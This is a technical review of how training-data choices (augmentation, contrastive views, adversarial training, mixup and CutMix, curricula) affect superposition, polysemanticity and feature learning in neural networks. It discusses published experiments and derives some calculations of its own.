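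As the strength of the noise in training increased, the representation moved along an ordered path. A linear model could predict the noise strength from the responses of a network it had not been fitted to. Eight kinds of augmentation moved the representation in partly different directions, about 60 to 81 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in such a large space would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart. Averaging the predictions of networks trained with different augmentations tended to help more when the angle between their directions was larger.

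The changes were not always large. In one experiment, He and colleagues added noise to a square patch of each training image and compared the effect with that of a new random seed. The noise moved the representation about as far as a new seed did until its strength reached about 0.2, and clearly further above that.

This distance cannot show whether neurons are monosemantic. In the earlier example, a 45-degree rotation made two monosemantic neurons polysemantic. Step 2 would undo that rotation, so the distance between the original and rotated layers is zero. The distance does change when the angles between features change, but it also changes when the network represents a feature more or less strongly, so the distance alone cannot distinguish the two effects.

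When He and colleagues left out step 2, the rotation, the ordered paths disappeared, even though all the networks in that comparison had started from the same seed. The overall geometry therefore changed smoothly with augmentation, while the responses of individual neurons changed irregularly. A researcher who followed a single neuron across augmentation strengths could see it switch features for reasons unrelated to the data.

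He and colleagues also looked at which images moved most when training occasionally turned images grey. In an early layer, these images shared simple properties, such as bright backgrounds or diagonal edges. In the layer before the output, they had no obvious pattern.

### How contrastive learning selects features

Augmentation has a more fundamental role in contrastive learning, which trains networks without labels, because the choice of augmentations defines the task. The method makes two altered views of each image and trains the network to give them similar outputs, while giving different images dissimilar ones. A property is therefore useful only if it survives in both views and helps distinguish the image from others.

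*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) analyses this selection mathematically. It models each input as a sum of sparse features and dense noise, which is present throughout every input. Without augmentation, the two views of an image are identical, including their noise. Other images may contain the same sparse features, but the noise is unique to each image, so the network learns the noise as the best clue for matching the views.

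The augmentation in the theory gives each view a different part of the input. In a simplified calculation, suppose every pixel has independent noise with variance σ², and let u be any unit vector. If the views are identical, the projections of their noise onto u have covariance σ². If one view keeps a random half of the pixels and the other keeps the rest, the covariance is zero because no pixel contributes to both. A feature spread evenly over many pixels still keeps about half of its projection in each view. The two views then share the sparse feature but not the noise, so the network learns the feature.

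This selection determines which features the network keeps, but not how they line up with neurons. The contrastive loss depends on the outputs only through dot products between them, and rotating all the outputs leaves every dot product unchanged. Whatever the augmentations, a monosemantic set of outputs therefore has the same loss as a rotated set that mixes features across neurons.

An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, is consistent with this. They trained a ResNet-18 with an ordinary contrastive method, then again with only a ReLU added to keep the outputs non-negative. As in the energy theories, non-negativity prevents the outputs from rotating freely. For each output, they measured monosemanticity as the share of activating images that belonged to the most common class. With the ReLU, this share rose from 1.0% to 12.3% on a set of 100 ImageNet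 classes and from 1.0% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. An output without a ReLU is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every image may count as activating it. With 100 equally common classes, the share would then be 1% no matter what the output represents.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the more monosemantic outputs were more robust. They froze the ImageNet networks and trained simple classifiers on either the non-negative outputs, which were more monosemantic, or the ordinary ones. Both gave 66.8% accuracy on clean data. With strong Gaussian noise in the test images, accuracy was 33.3% for the non-negative outputs and 28.9% for the ordinary ones. With 90% of the training labels randomised, it was 48.1% and 34.5%. Latents from a sparse autoencoder had smaller advantages in both tests. But the monosemantic outputs were also sparser, which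 may explain their robustness.

These results do not show the reverse, that training on noisy data makes neurons more monosemantic. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), noisy or softened labels made ReLU activations sparse in networks ranging from a single neuron to a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. But the noise was in the labels, not the images, and a neuron that fires rarely can still fire for two unrelated things.

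### Why superposition could make networks easy to fool

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be one cause of this vulnerability. In their toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

The capacity formula gives the size of the effect for a linear readout. Suppose an attacker can change the feature values by a vector of length ε. The most damaging choice changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with wᵢ, which shifts the readout by

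ε √(Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²)

For directions of length 1, this equals ε/√Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the capacity of feature i. A feature with its own dimension shifts by ε, a feature in an opposite pair by 1.41ε and a feature in a pentagon by 1.58ε. The formula does not contain the activation probability p, because an attacker can activate all the features together, even rare ones that seldom interfere by accident. Sparse data should therefore encourage superposition without protecting the network from the worst case.

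Adversarial training adds these worst cases to the training data, so it should discourage overlap. *Feature Purification* (2020) reached a related conclusion before the toy models of superposition existed. In its theory, ordinary training leaves each learned feature with small amounts of many others, called dense mixtures, and adversarial training removes them. The paper also found that, for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, adversarial changes looked more like parts of real images after adversarial training.

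Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the prediction in ReLU toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained one set of models normally and another on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, using the same range of feature sparsities for both. Adversarial training made the models less vulnerable and lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the normal model.

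Two details complicate this result. Vulnerability dipped at the sparsity where models used opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained models were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. Their measure of superposition adds up the squared lengths of all feature directions, assuming each stored feature has a length of about 1. If adversarial training shortens the directions, the total could fall even if the model stores just as many features.

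### Attacks on image classifiers

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces how training data affects adversarial attacks. It is a revised version of the paper that compared feature angles between training runs with different input correlations. The features are the classes, which the network has to represent in fewer dimensions than there are classes.

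In a linear toy classifier, the most efficient attack for changing one class into another should alter each input in proportion to how far that input's direction points from the original class towards the target. Attacks found by a standard search algorithm closely matched this derived prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

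Correlations in the training data determined how often an attack on one network also worked on another with a different seed. The transfer rate was 5% with uncorrelated inputs, 33% with paired correlations, and 98% with a global pattern of correlations. Strong correlations make networks arrange their features alike, so the same change to an input fools them.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect every class except the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The ten-dimensional networks were still vulnerable, so something other than crowding must explain most of those cases.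 The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

The effect can occur without a bottleneck. In transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These experiments test whether crowding affects robustness. Gorton and Lewis tested whether adversarial training reduces crowding in a full-size network. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 ImageNet classifiers that had received different degrees of adversarial training. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But activations that vary along fewer directions are also easier to reconstruct,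 even if the features overlap just as much.

Attacked images also activated more latents than clean ones. In the last of the network's four stages, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351. Interference would have this effect, but an autoencoder might activate more latents for any input unlike its training data.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure of superposition that works when the features are unknown. Their method, described in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, starts with a sparse autoencoder.

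1. Run many inputs through the network and add up the activation of each latent.
2. Divide by the total over all latents, which gives each latent a share pᵢ.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and the number of effective features, F = e^H.
4. Divide F by the number of neurons. A result above 1 indicates superposition.

Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features (F = 4). If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. In 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons, F correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed from the models' weights.

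The calculation of F doesn't use the angles between features, so F can change even when their overlap doesn't. For example, it rises if rare features become more common. Its value also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

F does not measure polysemanticity either. Dropout (switching off random neurons during training) lowered F by up to half in the paper's small networks. The paper cites earlier work in which dropout made neurons more polysemantic, because each feature had to be spread over several neurons to remain available when some were switched off. If both results are right, F can fall while polysemanticity rises.

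Bereska and colleagues tested adversarial training on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes and the size of the network. It lowered F in some cases and raised it in others. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower F.

| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on F |
|---|---|
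| Two classes | Usually rises, up to twice the original value |
| Ten classes | Usually falls, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, 8 neurons | Falls |
| One hidden layer, 512 neurons | Rises, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Falls by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Rises up to fourfold, but not at a quarter of the normal width |

Their interpretation is that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network short of capacity must drop some. This fits most of the results. However, in some networks with three classes, mild adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it, and some networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The gap between clean and attacked inputs also varied unpredictably, which matters because the statistical tests pooled both kinds of input.

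Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet result does not necessarily conflict with this. Telling 1,000 classes apart is hard for a ResNet18, so the result may belong with the cases in which capacity is short and F falls. Their toy models were also short of dimensions, by design. The rise in F in the late layers of the CIFAR-10 network is harder to reconcile with the view that robustness requires less superposition, since the network became more robust while F rose.

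Because of the same rise, reduced superposition does not easily explain why researchers have often found adversarially trained networks easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such networks may replace obscure shortcuts with features that people recognise, or that the benefit may be limited to networks in which the number of features decreases. Deciding between these explanations would require scoring how interpretable the neurons are. The SemanticLens researchers have such a score, but they list adversarial training among the experiments they leave for future work.

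## Mixing and interpolating training examples: mixup, CutMix and feature sparsity

Input mixing combines two training images into one example, unlike flips, crops and noise, which change one image at a time. For instance, a photo of a dog and a photo of a car might become an example whose label is part dog and part car. Features from unrelated images then appear in the same input, which changes how often features are active and which ones occur together.

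### How mixup and CutMix work

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed the simplest version. They draw two training examples at random and average both the inputs and the labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mixing weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) (1 − λ)^(α−1). If α is 1, all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A smaller α makes values near 0 and 1 more likely, so one image dominates, while a large α makes even blends more likely. On ImageNet, values of α from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, and large values made the networks underfit. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments used α = 1.

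CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another instead of averaging them. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, define it as

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

where M is a mask that equals 1 where the pixel comes from image A and 0 where it comes from image B, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The label is again λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B, where λ is the share of the area that comes from A. They drew λ uniformly in all their experiments.

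### Effects on activation probability and kurtosis

The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose that mixing two images mixes their features linearly, so that a feature with value f in one image and f′ in the other has value λf + (1 − λ)f′ in the blend. Suppose also that the two images are drawn independently from the same dataset.

1. The blended feature is zero only if both images lack it, so its activation probability rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)². For example, 0.05 becomes 0.0975.
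2. Its variance is the original variance times λ² + (1 − λ)².
3. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) is the original excess kurtosis times (λ⁴ + (1 − λ)⁴) / (λ² + (1 − λ)²)². This factor is 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and 0.98 at λ = 0.9.

An even blend therefore lowers a kurtosis of 100 to about 52. This drop is smaller than equally strong Gaussian noise would cause, because the second image also has heavy-tailed features.

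Mixing thus makes features denser and, at any fixed λ, less heavy-tailed. In the toy models, both changes make sharing dimensions less beneficial. But mixing cannot lower a feature's kurtosis below the threshold of 3, because the factor is always positive.

During training λ varies, and the kurtosis of the whole stream of blends depends on α. The table assumes a feature with mean zero.

| α | Where Zhang and colleagues used it | Blends with over 90% of one image | Kurtosis after mixing, if 100 before |
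|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ResNets on ImageNet | 67% | 101 |
| 1 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 20% | 90 |
| 32 | CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomised | Almost none | 54 |

At α = 0.2 the kurtosis rises slightly. Most features keep nearly their full strength while those in even blends become weaker, and this variation makes the tails heavier. The activation probability p still nearly doubles, but most of the added features are very faint. If we count only features with more than a tenth of their original strength, p rises from 0.05 to just 0.066. Mixup should therefore have little effect on sparsity at the usual ImageNet settings.

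### New collisions between features

Mixing may matter more for features that never share an image. If two such features each have p = 0.05, a blend of two images contains both with probability 2p², or 0.005. In the toy models, these features could share a dimension in opposite directions without adding to the loss until mixing made them occur together. Mixing might also break up chance collisions like those Lecomte and colleagues described, which persisted because the features never occurred together.

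Mixing scales the covariance of two features and their variances by the same factor, so their correlation stays the same. A projection onto the principal components therefore keeps the same share of the variance, but filtering out interference becomes harder because more features are active. If a layer can do either, mixing should favour projection.

Less sharing doesn't necessarily give each feature more room. In the main example of Guo and colleagues, an even blend would double the number of active features from 50 to about 100, thereby raising the critical width from about 265 to about 460. A layer with 300 dimensions might then have to drop some features it could otherwise have stored.

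Under CutMix, a feature small enough to fall entirely inside or outside the pasted rectangle either keeps its full strength or disappears. Its activation probability falls from p to p − λ(1 − λ)p², which is 0.0494 for p = 0.05 and λ = ½. Two features that never appear in the same original image now occur together with probability 2λ(1 − λ)p², or 0.00125, a quarter of the probability under mixup. CutMix therefore changes which features occur together but leaves their sparsity almost unchanged.

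Mixup and CutMix also differ under the energy theories of modular codes, whose prediction for uncorrelated features depends on the convex hull of the data. A weighted average of two examples lies inside the hull, so mixup cannot add a missing combination of extreme values. CutMix can, if one part of the image determines one feature and another part determines the other.

### Where the linear assumption fails

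A feature such as a dog's head is a complicated function of the pixels, so halving its contrast may not halve the response of a neuron that detects it. A neuron with a negative bias may not respond at all. Overlaid images can also contain shapes that neither original had. Yun and colleagues call mixup images locally ambiguous and unnatural, and their maps of which regions supported each class suggested that mixup made it harder for the network to pick out the relevant regions.

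Linear blending isn't essential for better accuracy. *Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation* (2018) tried 14 alternative ways of combining images and found that almost all of them beat training without mixing. An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that mixup works by changing the sparsity of features.

Mixed labels also change the task. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the input x is −1, 0 or 1 and the correct output is x². An even blend of −1 and 1 has the input 0 but the label 1, so minimising the mixup loss moves a model that computes x² perfectly away from the right answer. The quadratic toy model of Scherlis and colleagues also computes squares, so its kurtosis result applies to mixed inputs only if the labels are recalculated from the blended features.

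The conflict is less common when the model is flexible enough. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions, the classifier that minimises the mixup loss also minimises the original training loss, but gives an example where this fails.

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes how mixing changes the task. With the cross-entropy loss, training on mixed labels is equivalent to keeping one image's label and drawing that image's weight from Beta(α + 1, α), which tends to give it the larger weight. The network therefore has to recognise one image while features of another interfere. The classes of the two images seem to matter, since Zhang and colleagues found that blending only images with the same label did not bring the same gains.

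### Rare features that noise crowds out

In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) study how mixing affects which features a network learns. They model each image as a set of patches. One patch contains a feature that indicates the class, one contains strong noise, and the rest contain weaker noise. Each class has common, rare and extremely rare features, and each image shows only one of them.

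Early in training, the network learns the parts of its data in this order:

1. common features
2. strong noise
3. rare features
4. weak noise
5. extremely rare features

With ordinary training, a network learns the common features and then fits the remaining images by memorising their strong noise. After that, the loss provides almost no further signal, so the network never learns the rarer features. It classifies every training image correctly but can only guess on new images with rare or extremely rare features.

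Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, sometimes removes the strong noise and leaves the feature visible. The network then learns rare features as well as common ones, but not extremely rare ones, because too many patches contain weak noise for Cutout to remove them all. A network trained with CutMix learns common, rare and extremely rare features. Oh and Yun prove that when the CutMix loss is at its minimum, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output, however rare its feature or strong its noise.

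A small experiment with 300 examples and feature frequencies of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 confirmed this pattern. For these frequencies, the theorems imply test accuracies of 90% for ordinary training, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix.

The evidence from real images is less direct. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 reached 95.16% accuracy with ordinary training, 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix. The researchers also trained networks on a tenth of the data and scored the regularity of the misclassified images, since irregular images are harder to classify. The average score was 0.687 for ordinary training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. They take this as a sign that CutMix learns rarer features, such as those of oddly coloured frogs. But any method that improves accuracy might leave mostly the hardest images misclassified.

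Learning more features also does not make neurons monosemantic. The network in the theorems has one neuron for each of two classes, so when CutMix leads it to learn the rare features, each neuron responds to more features. The features are orthogonal in the input, so the theory does not cover a layer that has to represent more features than it has dimensions.

Oh and Yun point out that CutMix also memorises noise. Mixup with a large α seems to discourage memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues randomised half of the labels in CIFAR-10, an ordinary network fitted more than 99% of the false labels and had a test error of 44.6%. With mixup at α = 32, the network fitted about 14% of them and had a test error of 12.7%. In terms of the toy models, heavy mixing may favour storing features over examples, although Zhang and colleagues did not examine how the network stored either.

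### A second feature that the network does not need

Li and colleagues consider images in which each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to recognise it. Most images show both features, and a few show only one. An ordinary network learns just one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. It correctly classifies images with both features but only about half of those with one.

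Augmentations that remove part of an image, such as crops and Cutout, turn some two-feature images into single-feature ones, which forces the network to learn both. According to their theorem, mixing alone doesn't do this. It only makes the network respond more strongly to the features it already learns, by a factor of at least

0.6 / (0.6 − C₂ − C₃)

where C₂ is how much mixing weakens the image's own features and C₃ is how much it strengthens foreign ones. If both are 0.2, the response at least triples. The network then copes better with noisy images but has the same accuracy on clean ones. CutMix both removes and mixes, so it recovers the second feature and strengthens both.

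The theorem assumes that C₂ + C₃ is below 0.6, which keeps the image's own features dominant. An even blend violates it. Oh and Yun describe earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which mixup did learn rarer features than ordinary training. The results need not conflict, because features compete with noise in one model, while in the other they compete with each other.

Both theories predict that CutMix will beat Cutout. The table gives test accuracy in percent from three sets of experiments, including those in *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

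| Training | Li: VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Li: VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | Yun: ResNet-50, ImageNet | Shen: PreActResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Shen: PreActResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing or Cutout | 63.7 | 50.7 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 56.5 |
| Cutout | 66.9 | 54.6 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 59.5 |
| Mixup | 67.4 | 54.9 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 56.7 |
| CutMix | 71.5 | 59.1 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 56.9 |

CutMix was clearly best in the first three columns, but Cutout did slightly better in the fourth and clearly better in the last. In Li and colleagues' experiments, mixup also improved accuracy on clean images by 1.8 to 4.3 points, depending on the network and dataset, although their theorem predicts no improvement. Real images are noisier than the clean data in the theory, which might explain the gain. Neither theory determines whether the learned features share neurons. Li and colleagues' measure adds up a feature's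 match with all the neurons of its class, so it doesn't distinguish one specialised neuron from many mixed ones.

### Manifold mixup

In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) interpolate hidden states instead of pixels. They pick a layer at random, run two batches of examples up to that layer, blend the activations and the labels, and pass the blended activations through the rest of the network. If the layer follows the additive model h = Wf, blending two hidden vectors blends their features in exactly the same proportions, so the linear assumption that was doubtful for pixels holds at the mixed layer.

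Their theory assumes a network flexible enough to give any example any hidden vector. If a layer has m dimensions and the data has c classes, the network can reduce the loss to zero with a linear readout when m is at least c − 1. At zero loss, the examples of each class vary along at most m − c + 1 directions. With ten classes and nine dimensions, each class collapses to a point. With 100 dimensions, however, each class can still vary along 91 directions, so the theorem alone does not predict much flattening in wide layers.

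The flattening was measured in networks trained on handwritten digits by computing the singular values of each class's hidden states, which indicate how far the states extend in different directions.

| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.73 | 78.67 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 |
| Mixup on the inputs | 33.46 | 66.89 |
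| Manifold mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 |

Manifold mixup nearly halved the sum of all singular values except the largest, while ordinary mixup lowered it by 15%. Part of the reduction with manifold mixup is probably a general shrinking of the activations, since the largest value also fell by 39%. The ratio of the sum to the largest value fell from 1.52 to 1.29 with manifold mixup but rose to 2.00 with ordinary mixup.

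Flatter classes suggest the layer keeps less information about differences within a class, such as the slant of a digit. This could reduce crowding by leaving fewer features to store. But singular values don't change under rotation, so they provide no evidence about single neurons.

### The missing measurement

No published work appears to have measured superposition, polysemanticity or sparse autoencoder features in networks trained with mixing. The closest work is *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023), which compared ResNet-50 networks trained with mixup, CutMix and related methods. It used Network Dissection, which matches each unit's activations to labelled regions of images. The networks trained with mixing had fewer distinct concepts overall, though CutMix produced more units that detected objects. Network Dissection gives each unit only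 its best-matching label, so the counts do not show whether a unit also responds to something unrelated.

An experiment could start with the ReLU toy model, where the features are known. One group of models would train to reconstruct equal blends of two examples, and another would train on unmixed data with the same activation probability as the blends. If both groups arranged their features alike, feature density would be enough to explain the effect of mixing. Including pairs of features that never occur together in the unmixed data would test whether the new co-occurrences created by mixing have an effect of their own.

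The next step would be to train image classifiers under several conditions.

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | Baseline |
| Mixup with α = 0.2, 1 and 32 | Vary how strongly mixing changes sparsity and kurtosis |
| Blends with only the heavier image's label | Change the inputs without mixing the labels |
| Ordinary images with softened labels | Change the labels without mixing the inputs |
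| Blends of images from the same class | Make features denser without collisions between classes |
| CutMix | Create new combinations with almost unchanged sparsity |

The earlier controls for comparing datasets also apply here, especially comparing models at equal accuracy, because mixing can slow learning. Using the same unmixed images for every model, researchers should measure how selectively each neuron responds across all inputs and how well linear probes recover labelled features. They could also measure Bereska and colleagues' effective feature count.

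An experiment needs to test both narrow and wide layers to distinguish the two explanations. If mixing mainly changes the trade-off between sparsity and space, its effect should be strongest in narrow layers and grow with α. If it mainly removes chance collisions, wide layers should also have fewer polysemantic neurons, and mixing examples from different classes should have a larger effect than mixing examples from the same class.

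## The order of training data: curricula, sequential tasks and early experience

Two networks can train on the same examples in different orders. Standard training shuffles the examples, so every batch resembles the whole dataset. A curriculum presents easy examples before hard ones, and continual learning presents tasks one after another. Reordering the same examples doesn't change the overall frequencies and correlations of the features, so any lasting effect on superposition must come from the path that training takes.

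### How early features can constrain later ones

If the loss is convex (it has a single valley) and training continues until the loss stops falling, the final weights depend only on the data in the last phase. Some toy models of superposition have several minima, so earlier data can also affect their final weights.

Elhage and colleagues found that training took different paths in a model that represented two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions. Training first reached a solution close to PCA, then better, nonlinear ones. Some runs went straight to an antiprism, while others first organised the features into opposite pairs, presumably depending on which arrangement was closer. These runs differed only by chance, but a different order of examples could also bring a model closer to one arrangement.

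The model with two features and one dimension shows why a late feature is at a disadvantage. Suppose that the model has already stored feature 1 with a weight of 1 and outputs the mean of feature 2. The features are independent, equally important and active with probability p. If feature 2 now gets a small negative weight w₂, and the weight and bias of feature 1 stay fixed, the loss changes by about

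−w₂² (p/3 − 7p²/12)

This lowers the loss when p is below 4/7, the same threshold as before. But the gradient is proportional to w₂, so it is zero when w₂ is zero. The later feature grows very slowly at first, and every tenfold reduction in its starting weight lengthens the delay by the same amount. It then settles opposite feature 1, which stays in place.

### Superposition when tasks arrive in sequence

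Networks that learn tasks in sequence tend to forget the earlier ones. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to study what happens to individual features during this process.

1. There are 50 features with values between 0 and 1. Each task has its own set of features, which no other task uses.
2. A fixed random network turns the features into a signal of 2,000 numbers. Another fixed network assigns the example to one of 25 classes.
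3. A trainable encoder compresses the signal to nine numbers, or five in another version, and a classifier predicts the class from them. Each task has more features than the encoder has outputs.
4. The tasks arrive one by one. Training also replays some stored examples from earlier tasks.

To find the direction wᵢ of a feature, the researchers gave the encoder the signal for that feature alone. They defined the feature's representation strength as R = ‖wᵢ‖ and its superposition as

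S = Σ (wⱼ · vᵢ)², summing over all j other than i

where vᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. These two numbers determine the feature's capacity, which equals R² / (R² + S).

Sparser features overlapped more, as in the toy models. Superposition dipped at the start of each new task, then recovered and continued to grow. Wasilewski and colleagues interpret the dip as a rapid rearrangement to make room for the new features. However, S also depends on the lengths of the directions. If every direction doubles in length, S quadruples even if no angle changes. Changes in length could therefore explain part of both the growth and the dip.

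The researchers measured forgetting as a fall in R. They fitted equations that predict the change in R from R itself, S and the time since the feature first appeared. Weakly stored features that overlapped heavily with others faded fastest, especially soon after they first appeared. Strongly stored features faded little, even when they overlapped with many others.

The vulnerable features were those with the least capacity, meaning the smallest share of a dimension. With S = 1, a feature of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2. This link to capacity makes the result less surprising, but also suggests that capacity could help predict which features a network will forget.

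The evidence is still limited. Wasilewski and colleagues present these patterns in graphs without effect sizes, and the terms in their fitted equations varied between runs, although the signs of the main effects were stable. The study describes no control models trained on all the tasks shuffled together, so it cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of having more features to store. A shorter direction also does not necessarily make the classifier less accurate.

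### Easy examples first

The theory of curricula mostly concerns learning speed and accuracy. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) analyses a single-layer "student" network that learns to classify examples labelled by a "teacher" network. In the main case, the labels depend on only half of each example's inputs. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

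The student has to find the right weights for the relevant inputs and shrink the others. If the relevant weights already point in exactly the right direction, the formula for its accuracy reduces to

½ + (1/π) arcsin(1/√(1 + ΔQ))

where Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs, and Q is the total squared size of the irrelevant weights divided by that of the relevant ones. With Q = 1, the student classifies every easy example correctly but only 75% of the hard ones. Easy examples help because they reveal which inputs matter.

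When the student saw each example only once, starting with easy examples sped up learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. This advantage depended on the settings, and starting with hard examples could be better when the initial weights were large.

When the student instead trained on each set until its loss stopped falling, the order made no difference, because the loss was convex. To make the benefit last, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the weights learned in the first phase. The curriculum then improved final accuracy, especially when few inputs were relevant and the share of easy examples was similar to the share of relevant inputs. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, the curriculum could reduce accuracy, because splitting the data into two sets is itself harmful.

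They also tested the method on pairs of CIFAR-10 images placed side by side, where only the left image determined the label. Training first on pairs with a faint right image improved accuracy on the hard pairs, again with the penalty applied.

Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the order of training data could have a lasting effect on them even without a penalty term. However, Saglietti and colleagues note that curricula brought little benefit on standard datasets in a large comparison. Their student network has no hidden layer, so their theory does not cover superposition.

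### Sparse inputs first

In the theory of Saglietti and colleagues, sparsity means that few of the values in each input matter for the task. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, study sparsity in the toy models' sense, that few features are active at a time. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and we can treat −1 as an active feature. The network must learn a parity, the product of k particular values, which is −1 when an odd number of those k features are active.

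Parities are hard to learn from dense inputs, in which half of the features are active on average. No single feature then reveals anything about the answer. In sparse inputs, each relevant feature is correlated with the answer. If the average value of a feature is μ, their covariance is

μ^(k − 1) − μ^(k + 1)

while the covariance for an irrelevant feature is zero. In the main experiments, k was 5, d was 100 and μ was 0.98, so one feature in a hundred was active on average. The covariance is then about 0.037. If only 1% of the training inputs are sparse, shuffling them with the dense ones makes the difference between relevant and irrelevant features a hundred times smaller.

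Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network that sees the sparse inputs first can learn the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. If the sparse inputs are rare enough and k is at least 6, any fully connected network of similar size needs more steps when the inputs are shuffled. The lower bound assumes noisy gradient descent, and the curriculum result assumes that the layers are trained one at a time.

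In experiments with ordinary training of all layers, the curriculum reduced the number of steps and examples needed. Among the settings tested, the reduction in examples was largest when 1% of the inputs were sparse. But when half of the inputs were sparse, the curriculum increased the number of steps.

The proof also shows that after the first phase, every hidden neuron has nearly equal weights on all k relevant features and almost no weight on the others. The curriculum therefore makes the target learnable by producing neurons that each respond to several features, so faster learning does not imply more monosemantic neurons.

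### The order that feature frequencies create

Shuffled data can also lead to learning in a fixed order, because common features produce larger gradients. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* derives this order for a model with one dimension per feature. The i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^a, and the model has to learn the right multiplier for each feature. After training for a time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), it has learned a fraction

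1 − exp(−ct/i^a)

of the multiplier for feature i, where c is a constant. The time needed to learn a feature is thus proportional to i^a, and the number of features learned grows as t^(1/a). For a = 1.1, training ten times longer takes the model about eight times further down the list. In one run, the model had learned about 400 of 1,024 features at t = 1,000.

The model with superposition used a fixed random matrix to compress the features into fewer dimensions. It learned all 1,024 features in parallel, because each trainable weight affected a mixture of common and rare features. Its loss fell faster in the middle of training but eventually levelled off because it had too few dimensions.

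If this result applies to real networks, superposition would shorten the delay between learning common features and learning rare ones. But the random matrix stayed fixed, so learning a feature early could not give it a better direction. The model with superposition also had a ReLU and a bias that the other model lacked, so superposition may not explain the whole difference.

### Blurred images before sharp ones

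Newborns see poorly, but children whose congenital cataracts are removed later start with much sharper vision. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, suggested that this sharper start might explain why such children have trouble recognising faces. They trained an image network on blurred and sharp images in different orders. Starting with blurred images gave the network larger receptive fields and better performance across a range of resolutions.

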